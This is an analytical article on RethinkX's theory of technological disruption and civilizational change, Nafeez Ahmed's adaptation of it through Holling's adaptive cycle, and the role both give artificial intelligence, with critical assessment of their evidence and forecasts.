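# Nafeez Ahmed, RethinkX and AI as a disruption that could end or renew industrial civilization

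## What is RethinkX's theory of disruption and civilizational change?

RethinkX is a think tank that forecasts how quickly new technologies displace established industries. In 2020 its founders, James Arbib and Tony Seba, argued that cheap new technologies were about to overturn the five sectors that every economy depends on, and that the upheaval would either end industrial civilization or begin a richer one. Nafeez Ahmed, a British journalist and systems theorist who later worked at RethinkX, adapted the theory and gave artificial intelligence (AI) a prominent place in it.

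Arbib is a former investment analyst who chairs a family investment office in Britain. Pi Capital's *Stellar* (2025), a notice for one of his talks, describes him as a clean technology investor. Seba is a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and investor who has taught in Stanford's continuing studies program. The two met at a briefing on the geopolitics of new energy and transport technology and agreed that mainstream analysts were badly underestimating solar power, batteries and electric cars. They set up RethinkX as a non-profit to publish their own forecasts.

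The founding text, *Rethinking Humanity* (Arbib and Seba, 2020), lists six contributors, and Ahmed is not among them. He later directed research communications at RethinkX and was research editor of its report *Rethinking Climate Change* (2021). By August 2022 he was presenting the five-sector thesis in Project Syndicate, and by 2023 he had left. Before joining RethinkX, he had earned a doctorate in international relations at Sussex, written an environment blog for the Guardian in 2013 and 2014, and published books, including *A User's Guide to the Crisis of Civilization* (2010), that treated climate, energy, financial and political crises as parts of one system.

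### How a cheaper product destroys an industry

RethinkX defines a disruption as the rapid displacement of an established product or industry by a new one that is far cheaper or more capable. It starts with convergence, when several technologies, each improving in its own market, reach the price and quality needed for a new product at about the same time. On this account, the iPhone appeared in 2007 because touch screens, sensors, processors, lithium-ion batteries and mobile data networks had all become good enough and cheap enough for a $600 phone, which they had not been in 2005.

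Analysts can try to predict such a moment by extending each technology's cost curve, the path of its cost over time, to the point where the new product undercuts the old. Arbib and Seba look for a large gap, typically a tenfold improvement in what a buyer gets for the money. For example, Ford's Model T cost $825 in 1908, or about $41 per horsepower, while a carriage with two cheap horses cost around $820, or about $410 per horsepower. Because the two prices were almost the same, the tenfold gap depends on using horsepower as the measure of value. The comparison also rests on RethinkX's own estimate. Another measure, such as the cost of a family trip, would have shown a smaller gap.

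Adoption then follows an S-curve. Sales grow slowly until the product has 1 or 2 percent of the market, accelerate until it has about 80 percent, and then level off. Cars went from 11 percent of the American market in 1910 to 81 percent in 1920. Arbib and Seba give no equation, but the logistic curve, the usual one for this kind of growth, fits their numbers well. On a logistic curve, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters rises by a constant percentage each year, which was about 42 percent for cars in that decade. The same curve gives market shares of 2 percent in 1905 and 96 percent in 1925, and Arbib and Seba report shares below 5 percent and above 95 percent for those years. Such a fit is much easier to find afterward than in advance, because the early sales of a product that will dominate its market can look just like those of one that will stall.

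Feedback causes the acceleration. More buyers attract more investment and bigger factories, which lower the price and attract more buyers, while roads, filling stations, consumer credit and tax law develop around the new product. The same feedback works against established firms. They carry debts and fixed costs, so a modest loss of sales can bankrupt them long before the new industry has matured. Nokia's share of its market fell from 51 percent at the end of 2007 to under 3 percent five years later. Only a handful of the 13,000 American carriage makers operating in 1890 remained by 1920. The winners usually come from outside the industry. Neither Apple nor Google had made phones before, while Nokia's managers had an incentive to improve the phones it already sold.

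The effects then spread to other sectors. American farmers had grown feed on 93 million acres of cropland, and once cars had replaced horses, they could put nearly all of it to other uses. Arbib and Seba trace a longer chain of effects from the smartphone. It made ride-hailing possible, and its sales helped to lower the cost of lithium-ion batteries, which made electric cars competitive. In their account, combining these developments with self-driving produces robotaxis so cheap that people stop owning cars and the oil industry loses its main market. The early steps had already happened when they wrote, but the last ones were forecasts.

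### The printed book

Arbib and Seba use printing to connect markets to civilizations, and take it through the same steps. From the twelfth century, reviving trade and new universities raised Europe's demand for manuscripts faster than monks could copy them. Scribes wrote on parchment, and a single Bible took the skins of more than 200 sheep. Paper, which Islamic traders brought from China in the twelfth century, had largely replaced parchment by the fifteenth. Advances in ink, metallurgy and machining made movable metal type possible, and a modified wine press supplied the pressure. Johannes Gutenberg combined these in Mainz in the 1450s.

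Printing was much cheaper than copying by hand. Excluding typesetting time, a press produced a page about 200 times faster than a scribe. Gutenberg's first paper Bibles, of about 1454, cost 30 florins, a tenth of the price of a manuscript Bible. By 1483, the Ripoli press in Florence asked three florins to print 1,025 copies of Plato's *Dialogues*. A scribe asked one florin for a single copy, so printing was roughly 340 times cheaper per copy.

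Printing spread partly because attackers sacked Mainz a few years after the first printed Bible, and the city's printers left for Venice, Rome, Florence, Lyon, Paris and Valencia. Output rose from five million books in the fifteenth century to a billion by the eighteenth. Cheap books raised literacy, which increased demand for books. Church and state began to lose control over what people could know. Print spread Martin Luther's ideas and the work of Galileo, Descartes and Newton. Arbib and Seba treat this as the first wave of the technological change that led to the Industrial Revolution, and they see nation states, democracy and free-market capitalism as the new arrangements societies needed to use that technology.

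They do not give the printing press all the credit. The Chinese were printing books by 868, with much smaller effects on society. Arbib and Seba attribute the difference partly to China's writing system, whose thousands of characters removed most of the press's advantage over scribes, and partly to Europe's hundreds of rival states, which competed for trade and talent. This explanation is sensible, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on local conditions that cost curves don't measure. The timing is also awkward for their theory. The smartphone took over its market in ten years, but by their own dating Europe passed the level of ancient Rome only around 1800, some three and a half centuries after Gutenberg.

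### From sectors to civilizations

Printing belongs to the information sector. Arbib and Seba name four more "foundational" sectors (energy, transport, food and materials) and call the five together a production system, the means by which a society meets its material needs. They use the term Organizing System for the beliefs, institutions, rewards and government by which a society manages production. In the modern West this includes the scientific method, individual rights, democracy, the nation state and capitalism. In their theory, technology limits what a society can do, and the Organizing System determines how close the society comes to that limit.

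RethinkX uses the size of the largest city a civilization can support as a rough measure of that civilization's ceiling. By its estimate, that size has grown about tenfold with each new "order" of civilization since farming began.

| Order | Begins about | Largest city | Information technology | Organizing System (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çatalhöyük | 8000 BCE | Thousands | Word of mouth | Private property, barter, ancestral rites |
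| Sumerian | 3500 BCE | Tens of thousands | Cuneiform writing | City states, taxes, written law |
| Babylonian and Egyptian | 2200 BCE | Over 100,000 | Papyrus, scrolls | God-kings, courts, professional armies |
| Roman | 1 CE | About a million | Roman alphabet, bound books, post | Citizenship, full legal codes, elected officials |
| Industrial | 1500 CE | 10 million or more | Printing press, telegraph, telephone | Democracy, nation states, capitalism |

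All of these societies relied on what Arbib and Seba call extraction. They took crops, metals, fuel and forced labor from an ever wider area and sent the surplus to the center. Expansion produced a surplus until new provinces were so distant that they used more resources than they supplied. Growth then slowed, elites took a larger share of what remained, and the centralized system had few reserves against drought, plague or invasion. Rome, their main case, fed a million people with grain that came mostly through two ports, Carthage and Alexandria, so losing either put the whole empire at risk. The empire's territory reached a limit of about 4.5 million square kilometers, and it had to pull back each time it expanded further.

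A civilization in this position could in principle escape by adopting both better technology and a new Organizing System, but according to Arbib and Seba, no leading civilization ever has. Each one did more of what had worked before, fell into a dark age, and left the next advance to outsiders on its edge. They think the industrial order has now reached its limits, and they count climate change, rising inequality and paralyzed governments among the symptoms.

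### What Arbib and Seba predicted in 2020

They expected the escape route to open during the 2020s. Costs in all five sectors would fall tenfold or more, production would use 90 percent fewer natural resources, and waste would drop by a factor of 10 to 100. The incumbent industries in all five would collapse within the decade. Extraction would give way to "creation", in which people make what they need locally from materials available almost anywhere: sunlight, electrons, molecules, DNA and digital information.

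Many of the forecasts carry numbers and dates, some of which have already passed:

- Self-driving electric taxis would provide 95 percent of passenger miles in the United States by 2030.
- The number of American cows would halve by 2030, because precision fermentation, in which engineered microbes make proteins such as those in milk, would undercut cattle farming. By 2035 such protein would cost a tenth as much as animal protein.
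- Solar panels, wind and batteries would supply electricity at a total cost approaching one cent per kilowatt-hour.
- Oil would fall to around $25 a barrel as soon as 2021.
- Transport, energy, food, water, education, communications and 500 square feet of housing would together cost less than $250 a month by 2030, and half that by 2035.

Arbib and Seba call the disruption of the sectors inevitable but leave the fate of society open. With a new Organizing System, people could enter an "Age of Freedom" in which everyone has a right to the basic necessities and nobody has to work to survive. Without one, the world would enter a dark age and could support only a fraction of its present population. They also describe a dystopian breakthrough, in which a small group owns the new technology and no longer needs anyone else's labor or consent. They put the probability of muddling on indefinitely at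 almost zero. In *New Report*, the press release for the book, Seba said that the technologies that hold such promise "are also accelerating civilization's collapse", because they weaken existing institutions before any replacement exists.

### How much of the theory depended on AI?

AI had a small role in RethinkX's theory in 2020. Arbib and Seba list it as one of ten "key technologies", along with others such as batteries, solar panels, sensors, robotics and blockchain. They discuss solar power, electric vehicles and precision fermentation at length and project their costs, but they give AI no cost curve, dated forecast or glossary entry. AI appears as a component, either as software that matches electricity demand to supply or as one of several technologies that converge with the smartphone to threaten the oil industry. Self-driving cars, which are central to much of the economic argument,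 count as a transport technology. When Arbib and Seba write that the information sector has already been disrupted, they mean by the internet, the smartphone and social media. They do not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability.

AI matters more in their writing about government. They propose using it "first to aid and then increasingly to lead decision-making". Computers would simulate a proposed law billions of times, and citizens could change the assumptions and rerun the simulations. Voters might eventually choose only the goals, leaving AI to work out the means. Their evidence that this could work is slight. It is mainly that baseball teams simulate millions of games before signing a player, but baseball has fixed rules and agreed scoring, which politics lacks.

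They also list the weaponization of artificial intelligence among the flaws of the coming production system, and warn that present ownership rules would let a few people capture the gains from AI research that taxpayers helped to fund. They count control of AI, pandemics and the climate among the few problems that may need global management. They suggest a modern version of the Philadelphia Convention, which drafted the United States Constitution, to settle principles for using AI. So AI was part of the theory from the start, mostly as a tool of the future Organizing System and a hazard to it, and hardly at all as the cause of the transformation.

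Seba and Arbib's next book, *Stellar* (2025), seems to give AI a larger role within the same framework. It proposes a single root cause behind conflict, inequality and environmental destruction. The investor and columnist Eric Markowitz, who interviewed them about the book, describes the age they foresee as "solar-powered, decentralized, AI-driven, and regenerative", listing AI alongside solar power. He adds that the argument is not just about energy or AI. In another account of the interview, he gives the core premise as a move from extraction to technologies that can keep growing without outside inputs, which restates the 2020 thesis. An interviewer's summary is weak evidence of how much emphasis the whole book places on AI.

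### Does a pattern in markets amount to a law of civilizations?

Arbib and Seba extend their theory from markets to civilizations on the grounds that both are complex adaptive systems, whose many parts keep adjusting to one another. Such systems stay stable for long periods and then change abruptly. They call this pattern "fractal" because it repeats at every scale. As historical evidence, they cite the growth of cities, the limit of Rome's territory, and the end of the Bronze Age, when the leading powers of the eastern Mediterranean and the Fertile Crescent all fell between about 1250 and 1150 BCE. Much of this comes from the historian Ian Morris's *Why the West Rules – for Now*.

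The table above contains five orders and four transitions, which is a narrow base for a law. Arbib and Seba's own endnotes also complicate the most important collapse, that of Rome. Baghdad, Hangzhou and Beijing each reached about a million inhabitants after Rome fell, so by the book's own measure the Roman level of capability survived outside Europe. Arbib and Seba accept this when they explain that printing changed China less because China had not fallen into a dark age. At this point in their account, the pattern they attribute to civilization in general is the history of western Europe.

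The mechanism does not carry over well from markets to civilizations either. Carriage makers went bankrupt because their customers could buy cars, but no competitor was offering Romans roads, grain and law at a tenth of the price. Arbib and Seba themselves attribute the collapse to overreach and rigid institutions, and say a more capable order took Rome's place in Europe many centuries later. Graphs of both processes show a long plateau and a sudden break, but that similarity is weak evidence of a similar cause.

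The analogy works better where societies compete directly. Arbib and Seba cite the small squadron of British ships that defeated the Chinese empire in 1842, a case in which a state with newer technology and a different Organizing System overpowered an incumbent. Their observation that successful institutions resist change also applies to governments about as well as it does to Nokia. These cases help explain how the industrial order spread, but they do not show that a civilization must fall if it fails to reorganize. The theory also provides no measure of how well an Organizing System suits its technology other than whether the society survived.

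Recent writing on collapse also makes the choice between breakthrough and dark age look too stark. Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* covers the rise and fall of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. Kemp writes, as quoted in a critical column in Scoop, that past collapses were regional and "often beneficial for most people". According to New Books Network (2025), Lizzie Wade's *Apocalypse* draws on archaeologists who find survival, transformation and even progress in episodes that once looked like plain destruction. Neither book is a reply to RethinkX, but if many peasants ate better after their empire fell, a shrinking capital is a poor guide to how most people fared. Kemp does think that a collapse today would be global, which supports Arbib and Seba's sense of the stakes but makes the ancient cases less useful as precedents.

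Fewer reviewers have addressed the theory itself. Bio Based Press, in *RethinkX* (2021), found the predicted changes "by no means fictional" but asked whether the promised shared prosperity was too good to be true, and noted that RethinkX had prepared detailed reports only on food and transport. *Rethinking Humanity* therefore went well beyond the sector research available at the time when it claimed that all five sectors would fall together. Ahmed kept the five sectors but explained why civilizations break down using the adaptive cycle, an ecological model of how living systems grow, collapse and reorganize.

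## How did Ahmed turn it into the planetary phase shift?

Ahmed was predicting the end of industrial civilization ten years before *Rethinking Humanity* appeared. Ahmed's argument started from oil, climate and war, whereas Arbib and Seba started from cheap new products. *A User's Guide to the Crisis of Civilization* covers six problems: climate change, energy depletion, food insecurity, economic instability, terrorism and militarization. Ahmed argued that all six result from how the world economy extracts energy and distributes wealth and power, and that each makes the others worse. For example, industrial farming runs on fossil fuel, so expensive oil raises food prices. Hardship then feeds extremism, and governments respond with surveillance and force, which don't solve the oil problem. Ahmed later wrote in *The Planetary Phase Shift Framework* that the book treated two events as inevitable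 before 2100: the end of industrial civilization in its present form and the arrival of a post-carbon society.

*Failing States, Collapsing Systems* (2017) turned this into a feedback loop. Environmental and energy stress, which Ahmed calls earth system disruption, weakens states and causes unrest, which he calls human system destabilization. Governments respond by drilling for more oil or sending in troops, which worsens the original stress and causes more unrest. In Syria, one of his examples, a drought from 2006 to 2010 ruined crops and drove farming families off the land, while falling oil production cut the government's export income. Conflict followed in 2011. In his later summary, Ahmed writes that one can trace a "direct line" from such stresses to social breakdown, but the passage he quotes from the book says only that climate change played "at least an indirect role" in Syria. The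 weaker claim is easier to defend, because the order of events does not show how much drought and oil mattered compared with a repressive government and the uprisings elsewhere in the Arab world that year.

Both books mainly explain why the existing system is failing. RethinkX gave Ahmed a detailed account of what might replace it, with cost curves and dates. He combined the two accounts using a model from the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling, in which breakdown and renewal are parts of one process.

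### Holling's adaptive cycle

Holling studied how forests, insects and other animal populations change over long periods, and described a cycle with four stages. In a forest, it runs as follows:

1. **Growth.** Trees colonize cleared ground and spread quickly, using the plentiful light and nutrients.
2. **Conservation.** The canopy closes and growth slows. The dominant trees use resources efficiently and shade out their competitors, so the forest becomes stable but suits only a narrow range of conditions.
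3. **Release.** A fire, a drought or an insect outbreak breaks up the old structure and frees the nutrients stored in it.
4. **Reorganization.** Survivors sprout from their roots and new species arrive in the gaps. The next forest may resemble the old one or differ greatly from it.

In *The adaptive cycle*, Sundstrom and Allen (2019) describe these stages using three variables. Potential is the system's stock of resources and options, connectedness is how closely its parts depend on one another, and resilience is how much disturbance it can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. Potential and connectedness rise through the first two stages while resilience falls, so a mature forest is richer but more fragile than a young one. Growth and conservation form a slow "front loop", and release and reorganization form a fast "back loop".

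Small cycles also run inside larger ones, an arrangement Holling called panarchy. A fire in one patch of woodland usually stays small, but it can spread through the whole forest if the forest is mature and many patches have reached the same stage. This part of the model matters most to Ahmed, who thinks energy, food, transport and politics are all reaching a breaking point at once.

### The life cycle of industrial civilization

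Ahmed posted a long draft of his theory online in early 2024, as *'Global Phase Shift' as a New Systems Framework for Collective Intelligence*. The journal *Foresight* published the paper that November, after double-blind review and, according to Ahmed's *The Planetary Phase Shift*, several rounds of revision. By then Ahmed had changed "global" to "planetary". *"Planetary phase shift" as a new systems framework* (Ahmed, 2024) presents data on energy, transport, food and information, but omits the draft's separate discussion of materials. In the abstract, Ahmed replaced the draft's promise of an "Age of Abundance" with "post-carbon prosperity".

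The published text, which P2P Foundation's *Five Foundational Sectors of Civilization* reproduces at length, applies Holling's four stages to the industrial era. The growth stage begins around the fifteenth century with printing and European expansion. Ahmed cites the geographers Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin, who focus on 1610, the year of an unusual drop in carbon dioxide recorded in Antarctic ice cores. They attribute the drop to plants regrowing on abandoned farmland after 50 million indigenous Americans died, mostly from smallpox. Coal and steam then accelerate growth.

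Conservation begins between 1945 and the 1970s. By the end of the century the system had settled into a form built on oil, cars, industrial farming, centralized media, global manufacturing, liberal democracy and market capitalism. Ahmed cites the widespread belief that it would last, as in Francis Fukuyama's *The End of History and the Last Man*, as circumstantial evidence of its stability. Release runs from 2000 to 2020, when financial, environmental, energy and food crises converged across the world. Reorganization is now beginning, and its signs include solar power, batteries, electric vehicles and precision fermentation.

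Holling had already applied the cycle to the modern world, with very different dates. In *The End of Scarcity*, Ahmed approvingly describes a 2004 paper in which Holling placed growth after the Second World War, the approach of conservation around the 1980s, and the start of the back loop at the fall of the Berlin Wall. Ahmed's own cycle begins some 500 years earlier. They also disagree about the triumph of liberal democracy after 1989, which Ahmed treats as a sign of peak stability and Holling as the beginning of the breakdown. Ahmed's dates also vary between his own works. His later summary starts the front loop in roughly the eighteenth century. One passage of that summary places civilization in the release stage, while another places it in late conservation, just entering release. A forester can measure the age and density of trees, but nobody has yet defined the stages of civilization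 precisely enough to settle such disagreements.

### From boiling water to a whole civilization

Ahmed borrows the idea of a phase transition from physics. Water that is heated steadily stays liquid until it reaches its boiling point, then turns to steam, which has different properties. He argues that release and reorganization are this kind of change in a society.

The draft gives the fullest version of the reasoning. A system's "phase" is the set of rules and properties that define it. For a civilization, these depend on the five sectors of production and on the Organizing System that manages them. Each sector has its own adaptive cycle, and a change in one sector causes changes in others. For example, cheap solar power and batteries make electric cars more attractive, and cheap electricity lowers the cost of fermented protein, which could free land now used for livestock. Ahmed concludes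 that when every part of the system enters a phase transition, the rules of the whole system must change too.

The links between sectors are plausible, but Ahmed's conclusion that civilization is undergoing a phase shift needs more support. He offers many indicators of change, but no value at which a civilization passes from one phase to another, whereas physicists can say at what temperature and pressure water boils and measure the jump in its volume. Simultaneous change in every sector also isn't enough to show that a life cycle is ending. Between about 1900 and 1970, oil, cars, synthetic fertilizer, plastics and broadcasting transformed all five sectors in the rich countries, and Ahmed assigns those decades to growth and conservation.

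Ahmed also finds support in the shape of the graphs. As a new technology rises along an S-curve, the old one falls along a mirror image, and the two lines form an X. He sees the same X in a simulation of *Homo sapiens* displacing Neanderthals by exploiting scarce food more efficiently, and concludes that one evolutionary process drives both. But in a market with two products, the X follows from arithmetic. If the newcomer has a share *s*, the incumbent has 1 − *s*, so the lines cross at one half whatever caused the change.

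### Production as hardware, culture as software

Ahmed explains how technology and culture fit together using an idea from the physicist Paul Davies, whose book *The Demon in the Machine* describes life as a combination of hardware and software. An organism's hardware is the matter that takes in energy and gives off waste, and its software is the information, such as the genetic code, that organizes that matter. In Ahmed's version, a civilization's production system is its hardware, and its Organizing System is its software. A society gets into trouble when its software no longer suits its hardware or its environment, a mismatch he calls an "information gap".

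The comparison helps explain why new machines might not be enough. The same solar panels could enrich a few owners or supply a network of households that trade power, depending on the rules. But genetic information improves because many organisms reproduce and the poorly adapted ones leave fewer descendants, whereas there is only one global civilization, with no rivals for selection to act on. Society also has no programmer who can install a new culture. Ahmed accepts at least this last point, writing in *Superabundance is Coming* that redesigning the Organizing System "will entail social struggle".

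### What Ahmed changed in Arbib and Seba

Ahmed's largest change was to put energy return on investment (EROI) near the center of the theory. EROI is the energy a fuel supplies divided by the energy used to obtain it. If the ratio is *R*, the share left for the rest of society is 1 − 1/*R*. A fall from 20 to 10 reduces that share only from 95 to 90 percent, but a fall from 4 to 2 reduces it from 75 to 50 percent. Society can therefore ignore a long decline until quite late.

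Ahmed cites estimates that the EROI of the world's fossil fuels peaked around the 1960s and has since fallen by almost half. He also cites a projection that the oil industry will consume 25 percent of the energy it produces by 2030 and about 50 percent by 2050, which correspond to EROIs of 4 and 2. He calls the second figure economically and energetically impossible. Energetically, that is too strong, because an EROI of 2 still leaves a surplus, which disappears only at 1. Whether it would be economically impossible depends on the price of the alternatives. Ahmed also blames falling EROI for slower economic growth since the 1970s and for worsening recessions, but the energy figures alone can't support that claim.

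Ahmed therefore thinks the oil industry would decline even without the cheaper competitors that RethinkX expects to destroy it. He also reinterprets RethinkX's cost curves in physical terms. In the Club of Rome's *Civilisation could leap into a new era of superabundance* (2025), he calls the improving competitiveness of new technologies a proxy for improving energy efficiency. Elsewhere he equates a tenfold fall in cost with roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency. But prices also include wages, interest and rent, so costs can fall without an equal gain in energy efficiency. Much of what the printing press saved, for example, was scribes' time.

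Planetary boundaries, the estimated limits within which the earth's climate, ecosystems and other natural systems remain safe for people, have a similar role. Arbib and Seba expected the new technologies to need far fewer resources, but Ahmed treats low resource use as something people have to design for. In the published paper, he warns that a badly planned renewable system could supply less energy at higher cost and run short of materials. He favors building at least three times as much solar and wind capacity as present demand requires, which he says could reduce the need for battery storage by up to 90 percent.

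His second major change was to add European imperialism to the account of industrialization. In the draft, Ahmed accuses Arbib and Seba of systematically leaving it out. The published paper describes how the slave trade and America's textile industry helped England accumulate the capital for its factories. It also credits Islamic civilization with passing scientific ideas and methods to Europe, and colonized peoples with spreading ideals of liberty to the imperial centers. Printing still matters in this version, but mainly because it let such ideas circulate.

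The criticism is fair about the origins of industry, but it would be unfair to *Rethinking Humanity* as a whole, which describes conquest and forced labor as typical of every civilization based on extraction. Ahmed's own history is also weak where he says, in *The End of Scarcity*, that steam power ended the slave trade within decades by making muscle labor uncompetitive. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, early in the age of steam, and slavery in the American South then expanded for half a century to supply cotton to steam-powered mills.

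Ahmed also expects the transformation to take longer than RethinkX does. The draft calls many of RethinkX's forecasts "startlingly accurate" but says others, including those for self-driving cars and American solar installations, were much too fast. He thinks Seba's modeling gives too little weight to social and political barriers. The published paper sets RethinkX's dates beside more cautious ones and moves much of the transformation toward the middle of the century.

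### What could count against the theory?

Almost any news can fit Ahmed's categories. Failed harvests and political polarization count as release, and cheap solar power counts as reorganization. In *The End of Scarcity*, he cites polls showing broad support for climate action and international cooperation. He also cites the rise of nationalism, and calls these opposite trends "twin manifestations of the same fundamental process". The essays listed in Age of Transformation's *Planetary Phase Shift* extend the approach to the war on Iran, a weakening Atlantic current and a retreat by the oil cartel. Even a calm decade would fit, because Holling's model predicts calm during the conservation stage.

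Cumming and Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, set a stricter standard, with four criteria for a collapse. The system must lose its defining features, and must do so quickly, usually within 25 years for a society. The loss of people, wealth or natural resources must be substantial, and the effects must last for more than a generation. The years from 2000 to 2020 do not qualify, because world population, economic output and fossil fuel use all rose. Ahmed could reasonably reply that release is a process and that the worst is still to come, but that would make his diagnosis a forecast, which needs a date and a measure.

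Two pieces of evidence in Ahmed's draft could serve as good tests of his diagnosis, though he doesn't name a result that would count against it. One is the projection that oil production will consume a quarter of its own output by 2030. The other is "critical slowing down", the tendency of some systems to recover more slowly from shocks as they approach a tipping point. Ahmed cites research finding that recessions have become longer and larger over the past century, which the draft illustrates with British data. If oil production's energy use stays well below the projection and the next few recoveries are quick, the case for release will lose its best quantitative evidence.

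### Does the cycle explain anything?

Even if a society clearly passed through all four stages, the cause would remain uncertain. Cumming and Peterson reviewed 17 cases, from Rome and the Maya to fisheries and the 2008 financial crisis, and identified 14 mechanisms that can lead to collapse, including overshoot of natural resources, the growing effort needed to sustain complexity, capture by elites, financial speculation and contagion through networks. Because these can all produce the same four-stage pattern, seeing the pattern reveals little about how a system works. Cumming and Peterson consider the adaptive cycle a useful guide to thinking, but "nearly impossible to test empirically" in its current form.

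In their example, a fishery's catches become more erratic, which can be a warning of collapse. The cause may be that licensed boats have become too efficient, or that fishers no longer trust one another to obey the rules. Tighter regulation might solve the first problem but would probably not solve the second.

Ahmed's proposed mechanism is falling energy returns combined with environmental damage. In his account, this energy theory therefore provides most of the explanation, and the four stages mainly name the results. The cycle's own causal claim is that efficiency and tight connections make a mature system fragile. The 2008 financial crisis, which spread quickly through linked banks and markets, fits this well. But Cumming and Peterson point out that the networks that spread disease and conflict can also carry the trade and cooperation that rescue a region in trouble. They also warn that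 most studies of ancient collapse concern strongly hierarchical societies, which may tell us little about today's networked one.

Some of the research that Ahmed cites is more cautious than he is. The draft cites Sundstrom and Allen for the claim that researchers have found the cycle throughout complex adaptive systems at all scales. They do argue that it is ubiquitous, drawing on work in economics and archaeology as well as ecology, but they also acknowledge a "lack of empirical evidence" for it in real data, apart from a few studies, and propose indicators that could help fill this gap. The draft also cites Fath, Dean and Katzmair (2015) when it says the cycle is more than a useful conceptual model, although they call it a "powerful and useful metaphor". *The adaptive cycles of woodlands, croplands, rangelands, and fisheries* (2024) found that researchers still mostly use the cycle as a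 conceptual framework without testing it, and set out a seven-step procedure for testing it.

Ahmed denies that he is relying on a metaphor. In *Superabundance is Coming*, he says he tested the idea against data from the main sectors and found that it reflects "the core dynamics of change in human civilisation". The data do show rapid change in energy and transport, but these trends are weak evidence for his model when other models predict them too. In the draft he also advises against applying the stages rigidly and says researchers should revise the framework as new evidence arrives, which makes it more useful for planning but harder to refute.

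He also replies that the theory does not predict a single outcome. He considers the decline of the fossil fuel system inevitable, but thinks renewal depends on how people own, design and govern what replaces it. In IFLScience's *Human Civilization At Junction Between An Evolutionary Leap Or An Authoritarian Collapse*, he warns that the incoming Trump administration could block a successful transition by promoting fossil fuels and centralizing power. Researchers could test some of his claims by comparing regions that make different choices. He expects countries that share electricity across borders to do better than those that close their grids, and local ownership of solar power to spread its benefits more widely than control by a few billionaires. The results would be useful for energy policy, but they would not show whether civilization is in the third stage of a cycle.

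## What part does Ahmed give AI?

Ahmed counts AI among the technologies that could either support a successor to industrial civilization or wreck the attempt to build one. He set out this view in two essays in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information*, he argued that AI was not on course to equal human intelligence and that the danger lay in who controlled it. In the later essay, *AI and the Global Phase-Shift*, he placed AI in a history of information technology that begins in Sumer.

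### The fifth information disruption

Ahmed lists five great information disruptions: writing, the printing press, the digital computer, the internet and AI. In his account, each of the first four let societies operate on a larger scale. Writing preserved planting and irrigation instructions and standard measures of land and time, which helped the Sumerians run cities of tens of thousands of people. Small elites controlled writing for thousands of years, until printing broke their monopoly in Europe and spread the ideas that later governed industrial societies. Computers then sped up work in every sector, and the internet let almost anyone broadcast to thousands or millions of people.

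Ahmed's evidence for the computer's early effect is weak. He points out that the number of children in primary school rose by 500 million between 1945 and 1975, the first three decades of electronic computing. Hardly any of those children or their teachers had used a computer, so population growth and new laws on schooling are more likely causes.

The internet also created the problem that AI might solve. People now send one another far more information than their institutions can make sense of, and Ahmed sees no matching improvement in collective decisions. He blames this partly on ownership, because a few large platforms dominate the flow and competing political and economic interests can use their content as a weapon. He calls the result a new "information bottleneck". Societies lack a way to turn information into sound joint decisions, and more storage and faster networks won't provide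 one. Ahmed leaves open whether AI will help or make the confusion worse, and he offers no example of AI helping that is as concrete as the simulated laws that Arbib and Seba proposed.

### What the study of past societies found

Ahmed takes the idea of a bottleneck from what he describes as a Santa Fe Institute study of over 400 societies. The study is *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, by Shin, Price and colleagues (2020). Both the phrase and the number appear in a Washington State University press release, *Information tech played key role in ancient civilization growth*, where "more than 400 societies" describes the whole Seshat databank of historical and archaeological information. The researchers analyzed 285 polities, ranging from villages to empires, in 30 regions.

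Shin and colleagues started from 51 facts about each polity, which earlier researchers had combined into nine scores. Four scores measure scale: population, territory, the size of the capital and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The other five cover writing, texts, money, infrastructure and government. Shin's team then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that best account for the differences among cases. All nine scores rise together in the first combination, so it works as a general measure of complexity. It accounts for about 77 percent of the variation, and the second combination accounts for only 6 percent. The second mainly contrasts writing, money and texts with population and territory, so it shows which group is growing faster.

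As general complexity increases, this second measure falls, then rises, then falls again. Small societies mostly grew in size, moderately complex ones mostly improved their records and money, and the most complex ones went back to growing in size. Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold. Japan's Kansai region, for example, crossed the Information Threshold between about 400 and 500 CE, as its elite moved toward registering commoners and controlling them directly. By 600 it had a national treasury and a script modeled on Chinese, and its ruling clan had greatly enlarged its territory.

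The study supports a link between record-keeping and size in premodern states. Ahmed goes further, writing that a society without new information systems would stop expanding and then regress or collapse. Shin and colleagues only ask whether some collapses had this cause, and they say the databank is too small to answer. They also describe the thresholds as "elastic and porous". The Inca crossed the second threshold without coinage or a written script, keeping records on knotted cords. The evidence supports little more than the claim in a later paper by Kohler, Bird and Wolpert that the development of writing "may be" an important bottleneck for growth.

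The step from these societies to AI is weaker still. The data stop just before each region industrialized, and none of the scores measures printing, so the study tests only the first of Ahmed's five disruptions. Ancient states also had too few ways to record information, which is nearly the opposite of the problem he describes, where modern societies have more information than they can use. Ahmed acknowledges that the modern bottleneck is of a different kind, but that makes the ancient one only an analogy for it. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, wondered in Marshall's *Information drove development of early states* (2020) whether modern computing would bring "another growth in scale for polities". Ahmed treats the new threshold as something the research suggests.

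### How AI would speed up the other sectors

Ahmed expects cheap AI to accelerate the disruptions already under way in the other four foundational sectors. In energy, better forecasts of sunshine, wind and demand would let grid operators waste less power and coordinate many small producers. In food, AI can test thousands of combinations of yeast to find those that produce more protein, which would lower the cost of precision fermentation. In materials, researchers can use it to narrow millions of candidate substances to a few hundred or fewer before laboratory work. In transport, it would bring fully self-driving cars sooner.

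Transport matters most in this scheme because Ahmed expects self-driving cars to lead to robots that do most manual labor. A self-driving car has to sense its surroundings, model them and move through them safely. Adam Dorr, the director of research at RethinkX, told Ahmed that engineers could adapt the same technology to many other physical tasks. Ahmed regards the cost of labor as one of the main limits on what an economy can produce, so he expects these robots to make enormous prosperity possible.

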